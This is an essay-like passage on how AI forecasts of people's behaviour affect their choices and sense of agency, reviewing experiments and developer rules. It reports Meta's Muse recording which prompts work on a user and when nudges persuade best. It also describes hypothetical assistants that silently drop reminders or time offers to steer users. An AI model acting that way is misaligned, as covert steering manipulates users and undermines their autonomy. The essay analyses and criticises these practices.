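In a 1975 experiment by Hannah, Hannah and Wattie, participants took a personality test and then chose repeatedly between two card designs. Partway through, the researchers said that the test had predicted the remaining choices, and described its accuracy as low, medium or high. These claims were untrue, so any effect came from the accuracy people believed in. People who heard that the accuracy was medium or high went against the predictions more often than those who heard that it was low, according to Gorny, Groos and Strobel (2024), in *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?*

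Hannah and colleagues interpreted this as reactance. If they were right, a forecast that seems accurate can feel like a threat to freedom, as people who worry about agency assume. But these participants responded by asserting themselves rather than giving up.

Defying the prediction was also unusually easy in this experiment. Participants received the same pay whatever they chose, and neither design was better, so they lost almost nothing by picking the less attractive card. The runner, by contrast, would have to run five kilometres to prove her assistant wrong. Some participants may also have treated the predictions as a game and enjoyed beating the experimenter, without feeling any threat to their freedom.

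### An AI forecast of generosity

Gorny and colleagues used a real AI forecast and a choice that involved money. They recruited 754 people from the United States and Britain to play the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. Each participant decided how much of £2 to give to an anonymous stranger, and chance then determined which of the two players' decisions counted.

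Before the game, participants answered questions about themselves, including their age, income, religion and number of siblings. A model trained on about 15,700 decisions from earlier dictator games used these answers to forecast whether each person would give at most a quarter of the money, between a quarter and a half, or more than half. A typical forecast read "You will send Player B between 51 and 100 Points", with each point worth a penny.

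All participants learned that this AI tool existed. The control group read that they would not receive a forecast, and a second group received theirs directly. A third group read that a "human expert" had tested the tool and decided whether they should see their forecast. The experts were three people from an earlier survey who used AI tools at least once a week. Two had approved the tool and one had rejected it, so only some of this group saw a forecast.

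Economists would usually expect the forecast to make no difference, because it changes neither the money nor the options. Gorny and colleagues propose a model in which people also value the belief that they are autonomous:

value of a choice = its direct benefit − its cost + the value of believing oneself autonomous

In the model, either people are autonomous and often depart from forecasts, or their behaviour is determined and predictable and they rarely do. People don't know which is true, so they treat their own choices as evidence.

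Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks the two worlds are equally likely. She expects people to depart from forecasts 60% of the time in the autonomous world and 20% of the time in the determined one. Her belief that she is autonomous then depends on what she does:

after departing from the forecast: (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 75%

after matching the forecast: (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%

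If that difference matters more to her than the few pence involved, she will change her choice just because she has heard the forecast.

This account of reactance is neat, but it equates determinism with predictability. It also requires some self-deception, because if someone departs from a forecast to feel autonomous, the forecast caused the departure.

People who start with a stronger belief in their autonomy don't always have more reason to deviate from the forecast, although Gorny and colleagues also say that they should deviate more. In the example, someone who starts 90% sure that she is autonomous would be 96% sure after deviating and 82% sure after matching the forecast. She has less to gain by deviating than someone who starts at 50%, unless she values the last few points of certainty much more than the others.

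### Why people gave less

The table shows the average share of the money that participants gave away. The last two figures come from the researchers' statistical model.

| What participants read | Average share given |
|---|---|
| They would receive no forecast | 35.8% |
| The AI's forecast | 31.5% |
| The AI's forecast, after an expert had approved the tool | 31.7% |
| They would receive no forecast, because an expert had rejected the tool | 29.1% |

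People who saw the AI's forecast gave about 63p on average, compared with 72p in the control group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019) but small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. An expert's approval made no detectable difference.

If the model were right, people should have moved away from what the AI predicted, but there is little sign that they did. Gorny and colleagues found no significant effect on how far people's choices fell outside the forecast range. Their published averages also allow a rough estimate of how often the forecasts came true. In the control group, people whose choices matched their unseen forecast gave 46.8% on average and the others gave 20.2%. If w is the share of people who matched, then:

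46.8w + 20.2(1 − w) = 35.8

This gives w = 0.59, so about 59% of the control group did what the AI had privately forecast. The same calculation gives about 63% for people who saw their forecast. Announcing the forecasts apparently did not make them less accurate.

Much of the change occurred within the forecast range. Among people whose choices matched the forecast, those who had seen it gave 41.4% on average, compared with 46.8% in the control group. This is hard to interpret as an attempt to assert autonomy, because someone who reads that she will give between 51p and £1, and then gives 60p instead of £1, has still done what the AI predicted.

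Mild compliance might explain the pattern better. Without a forecast, a fairly generous person may think of an even split as the obvious choice. A forecast of 51p to £1 makes 60p seem just as normal and just as typical of her. Gorny and colleagues considered a related explanation, that people learned from the forecast what others give or what is socially appropriate. They found no significant differences between the groups in beliefs about either. But the forecast could also have changed which amounts came to mind, and questions about those beliefs might not detect that.

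The comparison is imperfect because seeing a forecast may have changed who ended up inside the range. If some people who would have given 40p gave 55p instead to match their forecast, the average inside the range would fall even if nobody became less generous.

People whose forecast the expert withheld gave 6.7 percentage points less than the control group, which is harder to explain. Neither group saw a forecast, so its content can't have caused the difference. Gorny and colleagues suggest that people felt the expert had treated them unkindly and were unkind in return, although the person who lost money was a stranger who had nothing to do with the expert's decision. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 12.5 percentage points. Judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the expert group had their forecast withheld, or some 65 people if the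 three main groups were of equal size.

If a remark about an expert can reduce giving this much, the smaller reduction among people who saw a forecast may also have had little to do with being predicted. The control group may also have been unusually generous by chance. The researchers compared every other group with it, so this would make all the others look ungenerous. Gorny and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people gave 28% on average in dictator games, which is closer to the other groups than to the control group. However, participants in this experiment chose before they knew their roles, which may have made all the groups more generous than usual.

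### Reactance and the accuracy of the forecast

Gorny and colleagues found some support for reactance when they divided participants by their scores on a questionnaire about resisting pressure and restrictions. Among the 346 who scored above the median, those who saw the AI's forecast gave amounts further below the forecast range than the control group did, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. Among the other 408, seeing the forecast made almost no difference.

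The difference between these two results is not itself statistically significant (p ≈ 0.09, calculated from the published standard errors). Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the game, so people who had just gone against a forecast may have described themselves as more defiant. The above-median scorers whose forecast the expert withheld shifted by 6.5 points, although they had no forecast to defy.

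The forecasts were also much less personal than they seemed. The AI assigned the middle range, between a quarter and a half, to 710 of the 754 participants. About 70% of the decisions in the training data fell in that range, so forecasting it for everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, compared with 61.7% for the AI.

Participants read that the tool was about 85% more accurate than a random guess. This is true if a random guess means picking one of the three ranges with equal probability, which is right 33.3% of the time. But always naming the most common range would be more accurate than the tool, at about 110% better than a random guess. The experiment therefore tests how people respond when they believe an AI has made a personal forecast, and can't show how they would respond to a forecast that really distinguished them from other people.

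Gorny and colleagues expect more accurate forecasts to have larger effects, since many of their participants received a wrong one. To illustrate this, they repeatedly drew random subsets of about 62% of the people who had seen forecasts, and found much larger effects in some subsets. But random subsets differ by chance, and these weren't selected for having correct forecasts. To test the idea, researchers would have to vary how accurate the forecasts are.

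Participants also answered one question about belief in free will and four about locus of control. The researchers used these answers to adjust their estimates but reported no test of whether seeing a forecast changed either measure. They didn't ask participants how much control they felt over their decision.

### Giving up a dollar to a hidden prediction

For their experiments, Naito and Shirado adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about prediction and rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Participants knew their choice had been predicted but didn't learn the prediction until after they had chosen.

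Box A always contains $1. Box B contains $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The AI makes its prediction before she chooses, so her choice cannot change what is in the boxes.

| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

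Causal reasoning favours taking both boxes, because this pays $1 more whatever the AI predicted. In evidential reasoning, the choice is evidence of what the AI predicted. If the participant thinks the AI can't be wrong, she considers only two of the four outcomes, $3 for taking one box and $1 for taking both, so she takes one box. This is what Naito and Shirado mean when they say that faith in AI can narrow the futures people consider.

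The runner might reason in the same way about her health insurance. Suppose her insurer has used her data to predict whether she will run tonight, and has already set next year's premium accordingly. Running can't lower the premium, but she might go anyway because people who run on a night like this are mostly people whose insurer expected them to. Believing that someone has predicted their behaviour may therefore make people try harder, though it may also lead them to give up if they make the fatalist's mistake.

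The next table shows the share of participants who took only Box B, or made the equivalent choice in a story. No AI made real predictions in these studies.

| Study | People | Random device or no prediction | AI prediction | Human expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: boxes, with a picture of a robot | 200 | 26% | 41% | Not tested |
| 2: boxes, with no interaction | 301 | 15.3% | 45.0% | Not tested |
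| 2: boxes, after a chat with an AI | 300 | 15.3% | 42.0% | Not tested |
| 3: stories about everyday choices | 303 | 10.6% | 26.7% | 36.6% |

In the second study, an average of about 43% of participants in the AI conditions took only Box B. In the first two studies combined, the supposed AI prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as an authority on their own behaviour. That estimate is too high, because some people also took only Box B when a random device had filled it. Compared with the random device, the supposed AI prediction raised the share who did so by 15 percentage points in the first study and about 28 in the second.

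Of these tests, the chat in the second study most resembles using a personal assistant. A chatbot running on GPT-4.1 asked participants about their last expensive purchase, their attitude to luck and whether they would gamble with something they owned. It was instructed to make them feel understood and predicted, describe their personality and end by saying that it knew what they would do. Yet these participants were not detectably more likely to take one box than those who had only read about an AI system, and they rated its accuracy about the same (62.9% against 62.1%).

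### Why taking one box did not pay

Even evidential reasoning favours taking only Box B only if the AI is accurate enough. Let p be the chance that it predicts a participant's choice correctly, whichever choice she makes. The expected payments are then:

taking only Box B: 3p

taking both boxes: 1 + 3(1 − p)

In Naito and Shirado's experiment, taking one box has the higher expected payoff when the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In Nozick's original puzzle, the boxes hold $1,000 and up to $1 million, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss. Naito and Shirado used small amounts so that they could pay people real money, which made taking one box much harder to justify.

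Participants estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average. By evidential reasoning, the expected payoff at that accuracy is $1.86 for one box and $2.14 for both, so a typical participant should have taken both boxes by either kind of reasoning. Participants who thought the AI was much more accurate than that could still have had a good evidential reason to take one box. But those who took one box and those who took both gave similar estimates of its accuracy, so high estimates can't be the main explanation for taking one box.

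Naito and Shirado respond that people also differ in how closely they link their choice to the one the AI predicted. Their statistical model, which treats each decision as a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning, fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential model and considerably better than a purely causal one. But it gave only an 83% probability that people relied more on evidential reasoning with the AI than with the random device, which the researchers acknowledge is not decisive.

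Participants' explanations suggest that they took one box for several reasons. One wrote that they had to "suppress my desire for security" because the AI was probably accurate, which is evidential reasoning. Others expected the AI to see them as cautious and did the opposite to outwit it. That plan fails with these payoffs, because if the AI had predicted that they would cautiously take both boxes, Box B would be empty and taking it alone would pay nothing. The study counts these people with those who deferred to the AI, even though they were defying it.

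Some of the choices may also have been gambles. People who liked taking risks were more likely to take one box, though this can't fully explain why the AI had more effect than a random device. People who knew more about AI took one box more often, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain the choice well either.

Every person who took only Box B gave up $1. This reduced average earnings by 10.7% if Box B always held $3 and by 42.9% if it was always empty. The loss depends on the AI having no ability to predict. If it had predicted each person's choice with 90% accuracy, people who took only Box B would have averaged $2.70 and those who took both boxes $1.30.

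### Human experts and repeated predictions

The third study used three stories. In one, a company has already interviewed you and made its final decision. It made an offer only if it predicted that you would not pursue interviews elsewhere. Another equally attractive company now invites you to an interview. Going can't affect the first company's decision, but when an AI had made the prediction, participants gave up the extra opportunity in 26.7% of choices across the three stories.

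The share was higher, at 36.6%, when a human expert had made the prediction. Predictions by a machine therefore don't seem to influence people's choices more than predictions by a human expert, at least in imagined situations. Some participants said they disliked companies using AI for such decisions, which may have made them less willing to go along with its predictions.

In the fourth study, 201 people played the box game five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for about half of them and two boxes for the rest. In the group with two-box predictions, fewer and fewer people took only Box B. Across both groups, the share of correct predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the AI never changed its predictions.

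Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the rise in accuracy doesn't show that people behave as predicted because they believe the prediction. The prediction also determined how much money was in the box, so someone who took only Box B and found it empty had a good reason to take both next time. They would have had the same reason if a broken wheel had kept emptying the box.

The researchers also report that the AI's influence persisted after its predictions repeatedly failed. In the last round, 30.6% of the people predicted to take both boxes still took only Box B, compared with 15.3% of people who had faced a random device in the second study. However, the predictions were correct for anyone who took both boxes, so they had failed only for people who took one. The people who faced the random device also played only once, so the two groups differed in more than the kind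 of predictor.

Participants did pay some attention to the AI's record. Their average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58% overall, but estimates rose by about one percentage point per round in the group where more predictions were coming true and fell by about 1.4 points per round in the other group. Users may revise their trust in an assistant in a similar way as they see its forecasts succeed or fail, though the changes in the study were small.

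As in Gorny's experiment, nobody asked participants how much control they felt, and Gorny's account of the card experiment also mentions only choices. The best evidence on how much control people feel when they think a machine knows their choice therefore still comes from the dummy brain scanner.

### Labels and self-predictions

Research on social labels suggests that people sometimes become more like the way they are described. In 2016 Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek reported experiments on adverts targeted at people based on their past online behaviour. Such an advert implies a forecast that the person will want the product. When people knew that an advert had been targeted in this way, they tended to see themselves more as it implied, for example as more concerned about the environment, and this made them more interested in the product. The effect depended on the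 label bearing some relation to their past behaviour.

A forecast could come true this way without making anyone feel less free. The runner might hear that she will probably skip her run, conclude that she isn't really a runner, and stay at home as a result. She would be acting on her own view of herself, even though the assistant had helped to form it. But the adverts mostly implied something pleasant or harmless, and people may be less willing to accept an unflattering label.

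People can also change their own behaviour by predicting it. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people to predict whether they would agree to a request, such as spending a few hours collecting money for a cancer charity. They predicted that they would be more helpful than people usually are. When they later received the real request, they agreed more often than people who had made no prediction, which brought their behaviour closer to their forecasts. Psychologists call this the self-prophecy effect.

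The meta-analysis *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) found a small average effect across many such experiments. Researchers disagree about the cause. A prediction may work as a mild commitment, or it may remind people of what they think they ought to do.

Asking the runner at noon whether she will run tonight is different from telling her that she probably won't. When asked, she makes her own prediction, which is likely to be the one she would like to be true. The assistant's forecast is someone else's prediction, and she may not like it. Evidence that people act on their own hopeful predictions therefore doesn't show that they will do what a discouraging forecast from someone else says.

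## How an assistant could share forecasts about its user

Participants in Gorny's experiment heard one forecast, about one small gift, from a tool they would never use again. A personal assistant can forecast its user's behaviour every day, and it can share those forecasts with the user or use them in other ways.

### What Dots and Muse do with personal data

In December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal assistants, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Dots learn what matters to their users and look for ways to help before being asked. A dot might notice that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy and request a refund once she approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can also sign in to websites.

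Their main rival is Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026. It can order groceries and call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which is based on Muse's internal instructions, gives the best account of what Muse does with personal data. Every hour Muse updates its files on the user and the people she has mentioned, and every night it analyses the day's conversations. It tries to infer goals she hasn't stated and records which prompts work on her. An example in the instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM". A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings.

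That note is a forecast about a user, but it is meant to guide the assistant. Similarly, no dot in OpenAI's everyday examples tells its user what she will probably do. For now, users of these products may have more reason to think about the forecasts their assistants don't share with them.

### Telling, acting silently and steering

An assistant that expects the runner to skip tonight's run could use the forecast in three ways.

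| Use | What happens | What she can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling her | She hears at noon that she will probably skip | Dispute it, plan around it or ignore it |
| Acting on it silently | The assistant drops its usual five o'clock reminder | Very little, unless she notices that the reminder is missing |
| Steering or selling | A film offer arrives at ten past six, when she is most likely to accept | Refuse the film, without knowing why the offer came then |

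Steering depends on a different kind of forecast from the noon message. The assistant has to estimate how much a message would change what she does:

effect of a message = chance she acts after the message − chance she acts without it

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she rents a film on 10% of evenings without an offer, on 12% after an offer at noon and on 25% after an offer at ten past six. The later offer raises her chance of renting by 15 percentage points, but the best forecast for any single evening is still that she won't rent a film. A company could therefore steer people profitably with forecasts too weak to impress any of them. Making the later offer to a million people like her would add about 150,000 rentals a night.

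Steering of this kind threatens users' control more than an announced forecast does, though it may reduce their feeling of control less. The runner wanted to relax and enjoyed the film that appeared, so the evening may feel like her own choice. The noon message is more likely to bother her, but it leaves her free to respond. A researcher who only asked users how much control they felt might therefore conclude that hidden steering was safer.

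Users' approval is a poor guide for the same reason. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models for signs that AI was undermining users' judgement. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgement.

An assistant can sometimes use a forecast silently without threatening the user's sense of agency. A phone that loads the map for the journey home is acting on a forecast, and few people would want it to announce every guess. Silence seems acceptable when the user can see the result, can easily reverse it and would agree with its purpose. The missing reminder fails the first test, because the user can't see that it was dropped. Dropping it could also make the forecast come true, since she may skip more runs without it, and her record would then seem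 to justify the decision.

Telling a user about a forecast doesn't make it harmless. An assistant could try to keep her inactive by giving her a discouraging figure, and she might believe it. But she could compare that figure with her own record, which she can't do with a forecast she doesn't know about.

Meta could argue that Muse's forecasts aren't really hidden, because users can read its files and tell it to forget things. The company also says it doesn't share the data with its advertising system. A user who found the note about late nudges could object to it, but TIME doubts that most users know about the files. Muse agents also pass on lessons with names removed, such as when nudges are most persuasive, so deleting a note may not delete what the company learned from it.

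### Genetic forecasts

Genetic tests have given people forecasts about themselves for years. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (2016), Hollands and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people who learned their own risk of diseases they could help prevent by changing their behaviour. Some doctors had hoped the news would motivate people, and others feared it would make them fatalistic.

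On average, telling people their genetic risk of disease had no clear effect on their behaviour. The effect on physical activity was −0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.08), so a large loss of effort is unlikely. The odds of giving up smoking were about the same with and without genetic information, though that estimate was much less precise. People who learned they had a risky gene variant also showed no clear difference in behaviour from those who learned they didn't. Most of the studies had weaknesses, and a disease risk is not a forecast of what someone will choose, but these people received serious predictions about their own lives and mostly behaved as before.

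*Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (Turnwald et al., 2019) is less reassuring. The researchers tested participants' genes but gave them randomly assigned results, so some people heard that they had an unfavourable variant when they didn't. In one experiment, 116 people took an exercise test. Those told they had a genetic variant for poor exercise capacity ran for less time and did worse on physical measures of fitness. In the other, 107 people ate a meal, and those told they had a variant that protects against overeating felt fuller and produced more of a hormone that signals fullness. Some of these effects were larger than those of the actual genes.

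The two sets of findings are compatible. Turnwald and colleagues measured people's physical responses soon after they heard the result, while the studies in the review mostly followed everyday habits over a longer period. In that time, an expectation may fade or other influences may outweigh it. If the runner hears at noon that her body copes badly with evening exercise, the first kilometre may feel harder even if the forecast is false. But that would be closer to a loss of self-efficacy than to doubt about her freedom.

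Dar-Nimrod, Zuckerman and Duberstein came closer to measuring the sense of agency in *The effects of learning about one's own genetic susceptibility to alcoholism* (2013). They gave students false genetic results. Those told they had a gene associated with alcoholism felt worse and reported less personal control over their drinking, but their intentions to drink did not change.

This result is some of the best evidence for the worry, because a forecast about a person lowered the control she felt. It also suggests that a drop in felt control doesn't always lead to the next step in the chain. Part of the result may be a demand effect, since someone who has just heard that she is prone to alcoholism can guess why she is being asked about control. A gene is also an unusually threatening basis for a forecast, because it suggests bypassing in a way that a late meeting doesn't.

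### Explanations that make recovery seem unlikely

Research on depression suggests that the explanation attached to a forecast can itself do harm. In *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions of their depressive symptoms* (Kemp, Lickel and Deacon, 2014), people who had been depressed took a fake biological test. Those told that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression became more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could manage their moods. They didn't blame themselves any less, although many people offer this explanation to relieve blame.

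Biological and genetic explanations of psychological problems seem to reduce blame when people judge others. The meta-analysis *The ‘side effects’ of medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) found that these explanations reduced blame by g = 0.32 but increased pessimism about recovery by g = 0.26.

*Fixable or Fate?* (Lebowitz, Ahn and Nolen-Hoeksema, 2013) found that people with symptoms of depression became less pessimistic and felt more able to influence their depression after seeing material explaining that the effects of genes and brain chemistry can change. This explanation was still biological, so the pessimism that biological explanations can cause seems to come from the idea that the cause is permanent. If an assistant attributes a missed run to the runner's "low-discipline profile", she may also conclude that the cause is permanent. The assistant could instead point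 to a late meeting, which she can move.

### Forecasts of a lapse

Addiction apps have a stronger reason than running apps to forecast failure, because a warning might arrive in time to prevent a drink. In *Machine learning models for temporally precise lapse prediction in alcohol use disorder* (2024), Wyant and colleagues followed 151 people in early recovery, who answered short questionnaires four times a day for up to three months. The researchers then built models to estimate the chance of a lapse in the next week, day or hour. Given one hour with a lapse and one without, the hourly model would rate the hour with the lapse as riskier more than nine times out of ten.

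That is impressive, but it doesn't mean nine in ten warnings would be right. Suppose a lapse occurs in one hour out of 200, and the app warns the user before 80% of lapses and in 8% of all other hours. Over 200 hours it would give about 0.8 correct warnings and 16 false ones, so if each warning told him he was about to drink, about 95% would be wrong, and they might give him the idea. The same forecast could be good enough for deciding when to ask how he is doing. Wyant and colleagues didn't share their forecasts with patients, so we can't tell from their study how patients would react to hearing them.

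A stop-smoking app called Quit Sense uses a simpler forecast openly. Before they quit, users record where they smoke, and the app later sends them supportive messages when they return to those places. Naughton and colleagues (2023) ran a trial with 209 smokers. At six months, tests confirmed that 12 people in the app group had stopped smoking, compared with 3 in the group that received usual care. So few people quit that the size of the benefit is very uncertain, and the trial didn't separate the effect of the messages' timing from that of their content. Still, the app illustrates a compromise between announcing every forecast and hiding them all, because users knew what it was predicting and why, but didn't have to hear that they were about to fail.

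### One future or several

An assistant could show its user where different choices might lead, instead of forecasting which one they will make. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* with 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were facing a decision between two options, such as going to graduate school or getting a job. Some only imagined their future with guidance. The others talked to AI versions of themselves that were 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their own voice. Depending on the group, they met one future self who had taken one of the options, two who had taken different options, or those two and a third who had followed a path the system invented from the participant's goals and values.

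People who met a single future self moved towards the option it represented. Nobody had told them what they would choose, and the system made no claim about which option was better. Seeing one future in detail was enough to influence them. An assistant that describes only the outcome it predicts is most likely could influence its user in the same way.

Those who met three future selves were more likely than the control group to adopt a new alternative. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* presents this as an expansion of human choice. That may be right, since people can't choose a path they haven't thought of. But the third future self could also have persuaded people, just as the single one did, and towards an option that the machine had picked. It would be useful to compare them with a group that read about the third option without meeting a future self who had lived it.

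The study also found that people's sense of agency beforehand helped to predict whether they changed their decision. This doesn't show whether meeting a future self raised or lowered their sense of agency. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 38 people, so a comparison between two of them could reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more.

### Choices in the design of a forecast

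There is little evidence on how to word a forecast. In the table, "tested" means an experiment compared the alternatives, and "inferred" means the advice is based on evidence about something similar.

| Design choice | Basis for it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| On request instead of unprompted | Unwanted forecasts may provoke more reactance | Untested |
| A probability instead of a flat statement | A probability shows that the other outcome is possible | Inferred |
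| Conditional on what the user does | People who met one future self moved towards it; several futures give more to compare | Tested in part, for decisions but not for felt control |
| With reasons she can act on | Explanations that stressed change made depressed people less pessimistic | Inferred |
| Open to correction | People accept forecasts more readily if they can adjust them | Inferred |
| Paired with a plan | Specific plans help people reach their goals | Inferred |

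In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people forecasting students' test scores were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Letting users correct forecasts about themselves also helps because a user may know something the assistant doesn't, such as that her six o'clock meeting has moved.

*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 94 tests of plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". The plans improved people's success at reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. Small-study bias may have inflated that figure, and participants weren't also given forecasts that they would fail. If an assistant offered both, the plan could offset the discouraging forecast, or the forecast could make the plan seem pointless.

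A poor version of the noon message would be: "You won't run tonight. You're just not a Tuesday runner." It states a likely outcome as a certainty and treats a habit as part of who she is. She can only go along with it or try to prove it wrong. If a film suggestion follows, she also has reason to wonder whose interests the forecast serves.

A better version would be: "You asked me to warn you when a run looks doubtful. You've run on 4 of your last 20 Tuesdays, but on 4 of the 5 when you'd decided by noon. Your last meeting tonight ends at six. Do you want to decide now? Shall I ask your partner to ring the bell? Have I missed anything?"

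This message contains the same bad news but also mentions the one thing in her record that goes with running more often. A message this long would become tiresome if sent every Tuesday, so after a few weeks the assistant could shorten it to the figures and the question. No experiment has shown that the second message would make the runner feel more in control than the first. Researchers could test this cheaply by sending different versions to different users and asking them that evening how much the decision felt like their own.

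### What the developers' rules say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, one of which is human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

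*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the document that does address forecasts of the user. The model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". So a dot that expects the runner to cancel her running-club membership should ask her before cancelling it. The passage limits how a model may act on a forecast, but it doesn't settle when the model should tell the runner that she will probably skip a run.

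Mowshowitz summarises the guidance on context as advice to use what the model knows about someone silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible for conversation, because nobody wants to hear a list of their own data before every answer, but it also means that users will seldom learn what the model expects them to do. OpenAI restricts steering more firmly. In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) committed not to allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines have not changed.

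He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't help with difficult cases. The case of the angry email is fairly easy, since most people would welcome a moment to reconsider. It is harder to decide what a model should do about a user who skips most of her runs and has never said whether she minds.

Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives and influence their beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. An offer timed for when the runner is most tired would probably fail that test. Claude should also, under the constitution, volunteer information a user would want, which could justify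 an unprompted forecast. But the constitution has no specific rule about forecasting a user's behaviour.

Both documents describe what the companies want from their models. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes, according to Newsroom America. A developer could also build a manipulative product around a well-behaved model, for instance by having separate software choose when to send each message.

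### When silence is paternalistic

An assistant that withheld its forecasts to protect its users' sense of agency would be making a decision for them. Suppose a man has been sober for three weeks, and his assistant estimates that tonight is the riskiest evening so far because he is travelling alone and has slept badly. If it says nothing, he may feel more in control until he is tempted to drink at the hotel bar. A friend who had noticed the same signs would find it hard to justify not warning him.

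Withholding the forecast also assumes that people are fragile, but the genetic studies suggest that most aren't. And it leaves the company knowing something about the user that she doesn't know herself, which is when the company can most easily steer her.

The strongest reason for an assistant to withhold a forecast is that some users don't want to know. Huntington's disease has no cure, and a genetic test can show with near certainty whether someone with an affected parent will develop it. Most people at risk choose not to take the test. A user might feel the same about a forecast that her marriage will end, especially since it would be far less reliable. But people at risk of Huntington's decide for themselves whether to find out, and an assistant that withholds a forecast without asking takes that decision away from the user.

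The assistant could ask its user which subjects she wants to hear forecasts about. It would have to ask early, because suddenly asking whether she wants a forecast about her marriage would itself hint at the forecast. Her answer should also limit which forecasts the assistant makes and uses without telling her. If she doesn't want to hear forecasts about her marriage, she has hardly agreed to let a company make them and use them to choose which advertisements she sees.
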